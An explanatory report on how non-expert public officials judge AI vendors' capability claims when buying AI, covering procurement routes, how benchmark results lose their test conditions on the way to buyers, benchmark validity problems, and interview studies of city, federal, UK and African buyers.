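# How non-expert officials interpret AI capability claims when buying AI for government

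## How do governments buy AI, and who judges the vendor's claims?

Governments get most of their artificial intelligence (AI) through procurement, the process of obtaining goods and services from outside suppliers. Few local governments build their own. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of those cities had no capacity to develop AI and instead bought products such as chatbots, translation services, licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and software that plans school bus routes. The company that sells the product, the vendor, is often not the developer that built the underlying AI model.

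Every sale of AI to a government involves capability claims, which are statements that a system can do a task, or can do it to a stated standard. The person who has to decide whether to believe them is often a non-expert official, meaning a public employee who helps decide on a purchase without training in evaluating AI, such as a budget officer, a lawyer or the manager of a benefits office. These officials may believe too much of a sales presentation, or turn down a good system because of results from an older one.

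UK public bodies awarded 554 AI contracts worth more than £1.5 billion in 2026 up to October, compared with 520 worth £1.18 billion in all of 2025 (Piggott, 2026, *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker*). Tussell, the market-data firm behind the tracker, finds contracts by searching their titles and descriptions for AI keywords, so the totals include computing hardware and probably leave out a lot of AI inside ordinary software.

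US federal agencies had committed $7.2 billion to AI contracts in Dawson, Denford and Desouza's 2026 count, up from $675 million in their 2024 count (*Federal AI Spending in 2026*). The underlying Brookings study, *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, covers contracts from September 2023 to March 2026, so the $7.2 billion is not one year's spending. The Department of Defense holds 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) counts $138 million in AI contracts at the Department of Health and Human Services. Officials who buy AI for health or welfare work therefore deal in much smaller amounts than the federal total suggests. For US states, the Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) puts the median AI contract at about $1 million, using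 a 2023 dataset.

### An ordinary purchase

In a formal purchasing process, a department first decides that it needs software for some task and writes a solicitation, a formal invitation to vendors to submit offers, often called a "request for proposals". Vendors reply with written offers, which contain many of the capability claims. A committee scores the offers and invites a few vendors to give a live demonstration. The government then picks a winner and signs a contract. Staff start to use the system only after the contract is signed.

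One procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues how a past IT purchase was scored. Ten city employees had each given every vendor 1 to 15 points on each of several criteria, including the project team's qualifications and the project plan. They then met as a committee, discussed the scores and chose their top three vendors for a demonstration.

Neither of those criteria requires a test result, and a well-qualified team with a sensible plan can still deliver a system that gets too many cases wrong. Cities also apply technical criteria, but Johnson and colleagues found that these were mostly the usual ones for software: security, ease of use, ease of set-up and fit with the city's existing systems. Buyers of traditional software seldom ask whether the product works, because they assume the programmers built it to do what it should. That assumption is reasonable for a payroll package,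 but not for a system that learned its behaviour from data, because such a system will make some errors even if it is programmed well.

How the city combines scores also matters. Suppose only one of the ten evaluators can read a test report. If the city averages the scores, that person can move a vendor's mark on a criterion by at most 1.4 points out of 15. They may also be able to influence their colleagues' scores at the committee meeting, if those colleagues listen.

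The vendor's demonstration is the closest thing to a test, but a weak one. A few examples chosen by the vendor show that the system can do the task at least once, but not how often it fails. Johnson and colleagues describe the demonstrations as pitch-like and found that sales representatives played a large part in teaching officials what AI could do. In one chatbot purchase, the city's team never considered the risk of false answers or discussed it with the vendor.

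Cities in the study had to sign a contract before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, so they had no real experience of the product until they had committed money to it. They often did not renegotiate afterwards, and some employees regretted the contract terms once harms had surfaced. One city struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

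Buyers can test AI products before committing to a large contract. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). Officials on one of them, the military image-analysis programme Maven, said they first gave several vendors small contracts and tried out their products.

### Routes that skip the steps

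Many purchases skip this sequence. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by other routes, but they relied on interviews in seven cities, skewed towards large ones, and did not count contracts.

Governments commonly set a cost threshold below which staff can buy something without inviting competing offers. In the US cities, an employee could often just pay with a government purchasing card. A procurement director explained that the thresholds use price as a proxy for risk. Price is a poor proxy for the risk of AI, since a cheap subscription can affect as many residents as an expensive system. For purchases below the threshold, the city writes no requirements, convenes no committee, and accepts the vendor's terms of use as they stand. An IT director in one city said his department struggled to find out about such purchases before they were made.

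The threshold for requiring a competition can be high. British councils, for example, need not run one for contracts below £207,720. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) counts more than 280 AI contracts, together worth over £500 million, that public bodies signed without any competitive process under the Labour government. The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. Good Law Project is a campaign group, and not all of the £500 million was spent on AI systems. The largest contract on its list pays two consultancies to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management. But the count also leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers, so in that respect it is too low.

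Free tools fall below any spending threshold. One city employee used a free transcription service that collected data without proper consent and may have handed residents' information to the vendor. Gifts can also escape notice. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift. When a tool is free, nobody has to justify spending money on it, so officials lose an obvious occasion to ask whether it works. But a city can choose to review gifts, and one in the study puts donations through the same central review as purchases, with a contract and a written description of the work.

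Governments sometimes pay almost nothing for AI. In the US, the General Services Administration (GSA), the federal government's central buyer, negotiates on behalf of all agencies through a scheme called OneGov. Under a OneGov arrangement, federal agencies paid $0.47 each for a year of Google's Gemini, and Google extended the arrangement again in November 2026 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Other developers now charge by use. *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026) describes OpenAI's move away from a flat fee, and *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that agencies get 40% off Anthropic's Claude models with no minimum purchase.

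OneGov also lets a buyer rely on terms that somebody else has negotiated. US states and cities do this through cooperative purchasing, which city staff call piggybacking. One government runs the competition, and others adopt the resulting contract without repeating it. The British counterpart is the framework agreement, a list of pre-vetted suppliers from which public bodies can order. By Piggott's figures, just over a third of UK AI contracts since 2018 went through a framework, compared with roughly a quarter of public contracts in general.

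A buyer who joins an existing contract relies on the first buyer's judgement, which was formed with that buyer's own residents and caseload in mind. This judgement can be better than one the joining buyer could make alone. GSA officials told GAO that they run leading models through a series of performance tests for USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots. A small agency would struggle to do the same by itself. But if the first buyer never examined the claims carefully, everyone who joins repeats the mistake. Joining can also rule out later checks. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used an existing contract to get a system that helps draft disaster plans, because a new contract would have taken too long. It then could not require the vendor to test the system after the award.

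AI can also arrive without any decision to buy it, when a vendor adds AI features to software that the government approved and bought without them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that such features also come in through renewals of broader technology contracts. Six of the people Johnson and colleagues interviewed described trouble switching such features off. One city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uneasy about its AI notetaker. One city employee told the interviewers that, as far as they knew, the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues in the same city said that it had.

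### When the vendor makes the first move

GAO distinguishes agency-directed purchases, in which officials start from their own need, from vendor-driven ones, in which a company offers a capability to an agency that has not specified any AI requirement. In one vendor-driven purchase, GSA bought software for tracking the maintenance of buildings and equipment, and it came with a customer-service chatbot. GSA officials said that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra and that no requirement had called for it.

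A feature the agency didn't request is hard to judge because the agency has set no standard for it. If GSA had asked for a chatbot, it would have had to specify what kinds of question the chatbot should answer and how often it should be right, and the vendor's claims would have had to meet that standard. Without one, almost any chatbot can satisfy the claim that "it answers maintenance questions". GAO also warns that a purchase without AI-specific terms leaves an agency more exposed to unexpected costs and to model drift, a decline in reliability over time.

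The argument for letting vendors lead is that it is faster. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the ordinary federal rules can take two years to award. Because AI changes quickly, the test results in an offer may by then describe a model the vendor no longer sells, and an official who relies on them may well underrate the models on the market. An agency-directed purchase also does not guarantee a clear standard. Defense officials wanted Maven's technology quickly, so they first funded it without well-defined requirements and found that they could not hold vendors accountable for what they delivered.

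### Who judges the claims

A large purchase involves people from several departments, each of whom can judge part of it. Programme staff, who will use the system or manage those who do, know which cases are hard and how a mistake would harm the person it affects. Procurement specialists can tell whether the competition was fair and the offers complete. Lawyers deal with liability, for instance whether the vendor will pay if residents sue the city over bias. IT staff check security and compatibility. Privacy staff, where a city has any, ask where the training data came from and whether anyone consented to its use. In some cities the elected council must approve every contract, and its members can ask whether the public wants the system at all.

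Deciding whether a test result supports a vendor's claim takes some training in statistics or data science, which none of these jobs ordinarily requires. Officials at all five federal agencies that GAO interviewed said they had too little access to data scientists and similar experts. Staff on a Veterans Affairs project that assesses benefit claims struggled even to write good criteria for choosing a vendor. *A Snapshot of Artificial Intelligence Procurement Challenges* (Autio, Cummings and colleagues, 2023) had already reported that government procurement rarely took performance and evaluation into account. Most of the officials interviewed for that report knew a fair amount about technology, so a wider sample might have shown worse results.

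Three of the seven cities in the study by Johnson and colleagues had set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, which could also cover free and cheap tools. The review's power depends on local rules. In one city, every department must request an IT review before it buys software, while in another, the police and the schools can buy software without consulting IT. Where reviewers could not refuse a purchase, many went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards, so an official may read the evidence correctly and still be unable to stop the city from buying the system.

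### The evidence behind a claim

An evaluation is any test of an AI system, from an afternoon's trial to a controlled study. To interpret one, an official needs to know which cases the testers used and what they measured. A benchmark is a fixed, shared set of tasks that lets buyers and researchers compare the scores of different AI systems. Developers publish many of their test results in a system card, which also describes the AI system's uses, limits and risks. A model card covers the same topics for the underlying model alone.

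Some government systems search for something, such as fraud in benefit claims or weapons in luggage. A false positive is a case the system wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all checked cases that contain what the system is looking for. An official needs to know the false positive rate and the base rate to work out how much staff time will go on false alarms.

Buyers get little help from official standards in judging validity, the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI do not yet exist because AI services are so varied and complex. Without the kind of certificate it could request for a fire door, a council buying a chatbot has to work out whether a test that used other people's questions shows anything about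 how the chatbot will handle its residents' questions.

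## How does a test result change between the laboratory and the buyer?

Several people usually handle an AI test result before an official reads it. Somebody runs a benchmark, the developer publishes the score, and journalists report it. A vendor then builds a product on the model and quotes the score in its sales material and its bid. An evaluator in a government office grades the bid. At each step, someone can leave out details the official needs or add claims that nobody tested.

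The early steps are easy to follow in the case of GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026.

### From the test to the headlines

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games without instructions, so an AI system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. A model plays through a harness, software that shows it the game and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that operates the benchmark, gives scores for two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has written for itself. The other harness, called the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize varied the effort setting too, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

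| Effort setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The same model scored from 38.6% to 99.9% on the same benchmark. Both test harnesses are legitimate. The standard harness tests every developer's model the same way, which makes it better for comparing models. OpenAI argues that the settings behind its 99.9% better match real use. A buyer would want to know which harness the vendor's product more closely resembles.

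OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opens with the 99.9% result. According to the notes at the bottom, OpenAI changed two settings for this test, reported the best scores from any effort level, and used a research set-up that may give slightly different output from ChatGPT. A reader who stops after the opening misses these conditions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) addresses this problem by proposing clearer reporting of tests.

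Developers also choose which results to put first. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index". Its *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) places Astra level with OpenAI's previous model on that index and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI reports similar figures, but far down, in a table.

OpenAI also calls Astra the best model for software engineering to date, and its tables put Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 on every individual coding test for which they list both. But Fable 5.1 leads Astra by 70 to 67 on Artificial Analysis's coding index, and OpenAI's table leaves that Fable 5.1 score blank. Fable 5.1 had come out only a day or so earlier. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, also ranks Fable 5.1 higher for software engineering, though it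 ranks Astra first overall. An official who hears only that Astra is "the best" cannot tell whether that means overall or for software engineering.

Press reports of GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score varied in how much detail they gave about the test conditions. *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Zhidongxi, announced nearly full marks on a test of "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as broadly capable as people). Its sentence reporting the 99.9% score does not mention a harness. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) also included the much higher result and the adapter behind it in its launch-day headline. In October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* gave both results and attributed the gap to the set-up, which shows that even a short news item can include the test conditions.

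noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, describes a bigger leap. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, commented that "arc-agi-3 is now saturated", meaning that scores had reached the ceiling. Within hours, the press was reporting his position as an announcement that the era of human-level AI had begun. Journalists may not have made that leap unaided, though. 李 cites reports that Brockman told a conference call that Astra might be the start of the "AGI era".

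### From the model to the score sheet

Suppose a vendor builds a benefits chatbot on Astra and offers it to a city. The vendor writes standing instructions for the model, connects it to a library of documents, picks an effort setting and adds filters. Any of these can make the product better or worse than the model in the developer's test. On ARC-AGI-3 at medium effort, changing the harness alone moved the score by 60 points. The vendor may not be able to explain such a difference, since it often cannot inspect the model.

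Vendors also run their own tests. In OpenAI's announcement, an executive at Cognition, which sells a coding assistant, describes Astra's results on the company's internal benchmark as state of the art. An executive at Harvey, a legal AI company, reports a significant improvement over OpenAI's previous model in early testing. Tests like these may suit a buyer better than puzzle games do, because they use the product's tasks. But both companies have products to sell, and neither executive gives a score or the number of test cases.

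Sales material also repeats the developer's omissions. MindStudio, which sells a tool for building AI agents, gives Astra's score on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath Tier 4 as 98%. OpenAI's table gives 97.6% and labels the test as version 2. The rounding is harmless, but without the version number a reader may compare the score with results from the earlier set of problems. OpenAI's introduction had already left out the version number.

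In the written offer, the vendor has to fit its evidence under the city's headings. Under "technical quality", it might write that the chatbot runs on "the world's most intelligent model, with a 99.9% score in reasoning". The claim no longer includes the harness, the effort setting or who ran the test. The vendor has also added the word "reasoning" and implied that the score is relevant to housing benefit.

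An evaluator reads this and might give the vendor 13 points out of 15, on a scale like the one in the city purchase described earlier. The score helps rank offers, but it combines the test result with everything else under that heading, including how well the offer is written. A colleague who sees only the 13 cannot tell whether it is based on a controlled test or a confidently written paragraph.

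Information can also be lost after the purchase. GAO describes a system the Federal Emergency Management Agency used to assess disaster damage from aerial images. Staff found that it had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, and they expected more errors in regions unlike those in its training images. They told the vendor but kept no record, so colleagues using the same contract elsewhere might have had to rediscover the problem.

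### Does the result support the claim?

A score may not support the vendor's conclusion even if it reaches the official with every condition attached. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford University guide for policymakers, sets out three steps for checking. The reader first decides whether the claim concerns a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, which is abstract and cannot. The reader then states the claim exactly, and finally asks whether the evidence connects the test to the claim. For example, good marks in arithmetic are decent evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, since arithmetic accuracy is a criterion, but they are poor evidence of intelligence, which is a construct.

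Salaudeen and colleagues use the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, as one example. The measured result is the share of Olympiad problems that an AI system solves, while the claim is that the system has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert. Such reasoning is a construct, so the claim needs evidence about the parts of it that the contest leaves out. The researchers name common sense, adaptability and metacognition (the ability to keep track of one's own thinking). An Olympiad problem is also fully stated and has a known answer, whereas a working mathematician has to find a question worth asking and notice when an approach is failing. Supporting the claim would require results from that kind of work.

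Astra has now helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, improving on the previous best bound of 240. This is far better evidence of expert ability than a contest score. It makes the claim about AI's expert ability in mathematics easier to defend than it was in 2025, but an Olympiad score alone is no stronger evidence than it was then.

Salaudeen and colleagues also examine claims based on GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level science questions on which experts with PhDs score only 65%. They largely accept that a high score shows a model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They want more evidence before anyone extends the claim to other sciences or to questions without multiple-choice answers. They find the score largely inadequate as proof of general graduate-level reasoning.

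The same check works for a public service. Imagine a chatbot that scored 95% on a written exam in benefits law, which its vendor offers to a welfare office as a source of sound advice. The guide lists five kinds of validity, and each gives the official something to ask:

- **Content validity** is about whether the test covers all the relevant cases. An exam question states the facts that matter. A resident may not know that a partner's income matters, so a good adviser has to ask, and a model could score 95% without ever asking anything.
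- **Construct validity** is about whether the test measures the intended ability. The exam may mostly reward memory for rules.
- **Criterion validity** is about agreement with an accepted standard, such as the ratings that experienced advisers give to the same answers.
- **External validity** is about whether the result holds in other settings. Residents may write in a second language or describe three problems at once, and the rules may have changed since the exam.
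- **Consequential validity** is about what happens when people act on the result. Someone whom the chatbot wrongly tells not to apply may never find out, and neither may the office.

The chatbot could turn out to be good at all of this. The exam score cannot settle the matter either way.

Turobov (2025), in *AI's perfect scores won't fix imperfect politics*, similarly argues that physics exams do not show whether someone has good judgement as an engineer. He also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to advise on the UK's compensation scheme for victims of infected blood. The model recommended rejecting the regulations and sending them back for revision, which Turobov considered politically impossible. One answer from a model that Anthropic has long since replaced is weak evidence about AI advice today, but his comparison with exams does not depend on it.

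### How good are the benchmarks?

So far this has assumed that the benchmark itself is sound. Researchers who check benchmarks keep finding that many are not.

In the largest review, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. Where a benchmark's creators defined what they were measuring, the definition was contested in nearly half of cases. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their questions solely from data that was easy to get. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. An earlier review, *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024), scored 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria and also found that most gave users no way to tell a real difference from noise.

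The missing error range matters to a buyer choosing between models. OpenAI lists six models with scores between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question selection from GPQA. If we treat the questions as a random sample, two scores in this range need to differ by roughly four and a half points before chance is an unlikely explanation. The best and worst of the six differ by 3.4 points, so a committee that gives extra points to the top scorer could easily be rewarding a difference due to chance.

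*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of crowding in 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29 of them. Keeping the questions secret did not seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Saturation can be good news, because if the benchmark is valid, the leading models can all do the task and the buyer can choose between them on price or security.

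High scores can also come from contamination, meaning that test questions or close copies of them were in the model's training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that the more contaminated or saturated a benchmark is, the less precisely its overall score reflects a model's quality. OpenAI was worried about contamination in ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100%. It built a second version from flaws of the previous three months, and Astra scored 39%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole drop. An official who saw only the 100% would still overestimate how well Astra exploits new flaws.

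Some benchmarks contain mistakes. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The auditor found major faults, such as ambiguous instructions or wrong answers in the key, in 25.7% of tasks. Faults were more common in professional tasks (38.4%) and medical tasks (41.5%), which are closer to government work, than in mathematics tasks (13.2%). These rates are rough because the auditor also makes mistakes. On one coding benchmark, it found 14 of the 21 problems that the maintainers had separately fixed, and some of its other findings were not on their list.

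Faulty tasks often make AI look worse than it is, because a model can give the right answer and still be marked wrong. When Wang and colleagues removed the faulty tasks from two popular coding benchmarks, average scores rose by 9.9% and 9.6%.

Mistakes also spread from older datasets to newer benchmarks. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced wrong answers that benchmark makers had copied unchanged. Translation creates new mistakes, because a translated question can end up with a different correct answer from the original. This matters to governments that serve residents in several languages. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on an Arabic-language model, reports that its developers checked 69,168 Arabic test items and removed 5.3%, including 18.2% of one medical benchmark.

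A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still measure something other than what it is meant to. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Reasoning tests should agree with one another more than with knowledge tests if they measure something distinct, but often they did not. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, tracked models' rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. Commercial developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, so a city lawyer who asks about discrimination may receive a score that mostly measures reasoning.

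### Old results and changed versions

A sound test result can also go out of date. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, and the original version had 48. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, by a QbitAI journalist who signs as henry (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version.

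The first and last figures are not exactly comparable because the version changed. The middle figures are imprecise because they rest on small numbers of solved problems. GPT-5 Pro, for example, solved six problems in each of two runs, but not all the same six. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 and 55% of the ones Epoch AI had kept back, so there is no sign that access helped its score. Even with these limitations, the overall picture is of very fast progress.

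Government purchasing can be much slower. Veterans Affairs leaders say a contract can take two years, so an agency that started such a purchase in July 2025 would sign in July 2027. Fourteen months in, the best score in its files would already be about 90 points below the current best. An official who concluded from those files that AI cannot do advanced mathematics would be badly wrong, despite having read the evidence correctly. People with a professional interest in AI can be wrong too. At one point, traders in Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* put the chance of a score of 90% or more by the end of 2026 at 4%.

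Officials would also misread the results if they corrected for this by assuming that AI had improved as fast at everything. On the revised Tier 4 mathematics benchmark, Astra scored 97.6%, compared with 83.0% for OpenAI's previous model. On HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, the score rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. A welfare office needs a recent result on tasks like its own, because progress in mathematics is a poor guide to progress on those tasks.

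The buyer may also get a different version from the one tested, even when the name is the same. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, is slightly different in ChatGPT's ordinary chat from the version it sells to software developers. Safeguards can make the difference much larger. OpenAI ran ExploitBench on Astra without the safeguards it puts on the public product, which refuses to write working attacks. A government security team that bought Astra for its 100% score would therefore find that it refuses to do the task in the test.

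Benchmarks also change while keeping the same name. *Jais 3* notes that version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents that work at a computer's command line, revised 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. If a vendor's score rose between the two versions, the product may have improved, or the test may just have become easier.

A newer version is not always worth buying. OpenAI charges two and a half times as much for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol, although both have the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. General Services Administration officials told GAO that they keep testing models for USAi partly because they need to know whether a new version justifies its price, which is often much higher.

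## What do officials do with the performance figures they are given?

Even a recent, sound and relevant test result is useful only if officials can judge it. The most direct evidence on how they read such results comes from the city interviews by Johnson and colleagues. Their prepared questions covered which measures the city expected vendors to report and whether anyone checked the claims on the city's own data.

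### Who took part in the city interviews

The researchers started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in three more. They invited eight cities and seven agreed. In each city, the first people they met suggested colleagues. Personal introductions mattered; one participant said their department was wary of research led by strangers. Of the 19 participants, 16 worked in IT or innovation departments, some as chief technology officer or chief data officer. Only three worked in cities with fewer than 200,000 residents.

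Most of the interviewees probably knew more about technology than the average budget officer or benefits manager. If they had trouble with performance figures, less technical officials probably have more. The sample could also exaggerate some problems. People who have fought with a vendor have more reason to accept an interview, and the interviewers told participants that they were interested in risks and effects on society, which made participants more likely to bring up harms than useful systems that a city turned down.

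A sample like this can show that a problem exists and how it comes about, but not how common it is. Even a random sample of seven cities would be far too small for that. If one of the seven had a problem, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of all cities with it would run from below 1% to 58%.

### Asking for a figure and reading it

Employees of cities without AI standards were often unsure what to ask vendors. One procurement specialist said, "I don't really know what the risks are to working with AI," and felt that she was failing at her job as a result. Vendors often did not report basic information unless somebody asked. This is how a city could buy the chatbot described earlier without anyone raising the risk of false answers. The officials in that case never asked for an error rate, so they had none to interpret.

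The questions officials ask vendors depend partly on their city's existing priorities. One employee said that her department's focus on privacy led her to ask vendors how they had compiled their training data and whether people had consented to its use. In cities without privacy or surveillance policies, employees spoke much more favourably about AI for policing. Questions about consent are worth asking, but officials can't tell from the answers how often a system is wrong.

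A privacy manager whom Johnson and colleagues call Jennifer said her department asked vendors for a performance figure, the R-squared value, but could not tell whether the answer was good. R-squared is the share of the variation in a quantity that a model's predictions account for. A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

Suppose a vendor's model predicts how many calls a city helpline will get each day, and the vendor reports an R-squared of 0.8. If the number of calls typically varies by about 100 around its average, the predictions will typically be off by about 45 calls (100 × √0.2). At a busier helpline, where the number varies by about 1,000, the same R-squared means typical errors of about 450 calls. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on how many staff the manager can call in at short notice. If a spreadsheet that uses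 only the day of the week already reaches an R-squared of 0.75, the city may not want to pay much for the model. R-squared is usually unsuitable for a chatbot, which answers questions instead of predicting a quantity.

There is therefore no general answer to whether 0.8 is good, and Jennifer was right to be unsure. She and two other interviewees wanted clear guidance on what levels of accuracy to accept. The templates and guidelines available to cities leave this to each city by design, so that it can decide how much risk to tolerate. This makes sense because a mistranslated eviction notice does far more harm than a mistranslated notice about park opening hours. But it leaves the decision to people who have said they can't make it.

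Jennifer's department at least knew that it could not interpret the figure. Interviews can reveal this kind of difficulty, but they often miss confident mistakes, because an official who has misread a test result without noticing has nothing to report. Johnson and colleagues did not give anyone a test result and check what they made of it. Their interviews are good evidence that some officials receive figures they cannot use, but much weaker evidence on whether officials draw conclusions that the figures do not support.

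Even an expert could not compare some of the figures without knowing more about the tests behind them. For many public services there is no shared benchmark, so vendors reported results on their own private datasets. If one vendor reports 94% accuracy and another 91%, the first may have a better product or may just have used easier cases. Vendors also turned down three interviewees who asked for accuracy figures broken down, for example by demographic group.

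When a vendor of autonomous drones told a city openly about its system's limits, the city changed its rules so that staff would not use the drones where the system was less accurate. Officials don't need to know any statistics to act on a warning about where a product works badly.

### The same problem in other governments

GAO studied much bigger buyers than city governments, which may be unusually short of experts. It examined 13 AI purchases, four each by the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, three by Veterans Affairs and two by the General Services Administration. It analysed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials in charge. It also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Department of Commerce, but examined no purchases there. GAO chose the 13 purchases for variety and says they do not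 represent federal purchases in general.

All five agencies reported a shortage of technical experts, but their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because GAO first picked out the challenges that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed that each was an issue at all five. Also, few officials would say they have plenty of data scientists if asked. On the other hand, GAO chose Defense and Homeland Security partly because they were relatively experienced at buying AI, so they should have been better supplied with experts than most agencies.

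A Veterans Affairs team told GAO that it lacked the technical expertise to set effective evaluation factors, the criteria a federal agency uses to choose a vendor. Agencies set these factors before they compare offers, so the team's problem started before any test results arrived.

The evaluation factors influence what vendors put in their offers. If a factor is "experience with AI", vendors will describe their past projects, but if it is "error rate when reading scanned medical records", they have to give an error rate or admit that they have none. A team that does not know which figure to request may have to choose between offers that do not include it.

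Expert shortages also cause delays. At the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, officials buying software to detect unusual network activity said that poor access to data scientists and security specialists had slowed the work. The military's Maven programme dealt with the problem by building teams that included computer scientists, software engineers and testing staff, which would be hard for a small city to do.

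British evidence is similar. *Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, examines how English councils buy AI. It draws on interviews with 29 experts from 19 organisations and a workshop with 17 participants. Participants who knew AI well said that many council buyers lack the skills to interpret the technical information in vendors' offers. They were describing other people, and some interviewees worked for vendors, so this finding is less direct than Jennifer's account of her own department. But some council staff in data and digital jobs also said that colleagues left them out of purchasing discussions or brought them in after the decision, so some councils had relevant expertise and didn't use it.

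In autumn 2022 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which British regulators work together, held two workshops with 23 vendors and buyers from the public and private sectors. According to DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems*, participants had heard procurement teams ask whether a product contained an algorithm. Practically all software does, so the buyer would learn very little from a yes. Vendors also complained that standard questionnaires were full of questions irrelevant to their product.

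Some of the vendors worried that competitors were winning contracts by quoting whichever measure made them look best. A vendor can also choose flattering test cases, for instance by testing age-estimation software on photographs taken in ideal conditions. Vendors tend to think the worst of their competitors, but they are well placed to know which sales methods work, and quoting the most favorable measure works only if buyers don't ask about the others. In the commentary *Procuring AI without understanding it. Way to go?*, the procurement law scholar Sanchez-Graells called it "extremely worrying" that buyers were procuring AI they did not understand, but advised caution because the sample was small.

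The problem also occurs outside rich countries. *Human-centered artificial intelligence for the public sector* (Nagitta, Mugurusi and colleagues, 2022) draws on three focus groups with 32 people in Uganda and interviews with six people in Kenya. Governments there mostly bought finished products, such as medical diagnostic equipment and face-recognition cameras. Procurement staff brought in users, data scientists and IT experts early on, but the discussions were usually about what the system needed to do and how much it cost, and rarely about how it might harm the public. The buyers also assumed, sometimes wrongly, that the future users understood the technology.

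Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk “expensive failures” without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* states that many agencies buy ready-made AI tools without the expertise to check what vendors say about them. Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* reports that the partnership, a non-profit that works on public contracting, based its research on interviews and workshops with more than 50 public-sector practitioners. Autio and colleagues also include technical familiarity among their five categories of challenge, in a paper that Google Cloud, which sells AI, helped to fund.

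These projects used different participants in different countries, and all of them found officials who could not judge vendors' claims, so the problem is very unlikely to be limited to seven American cities. None of the projects drew a random sample, so they do not show what share of officials have this problem.

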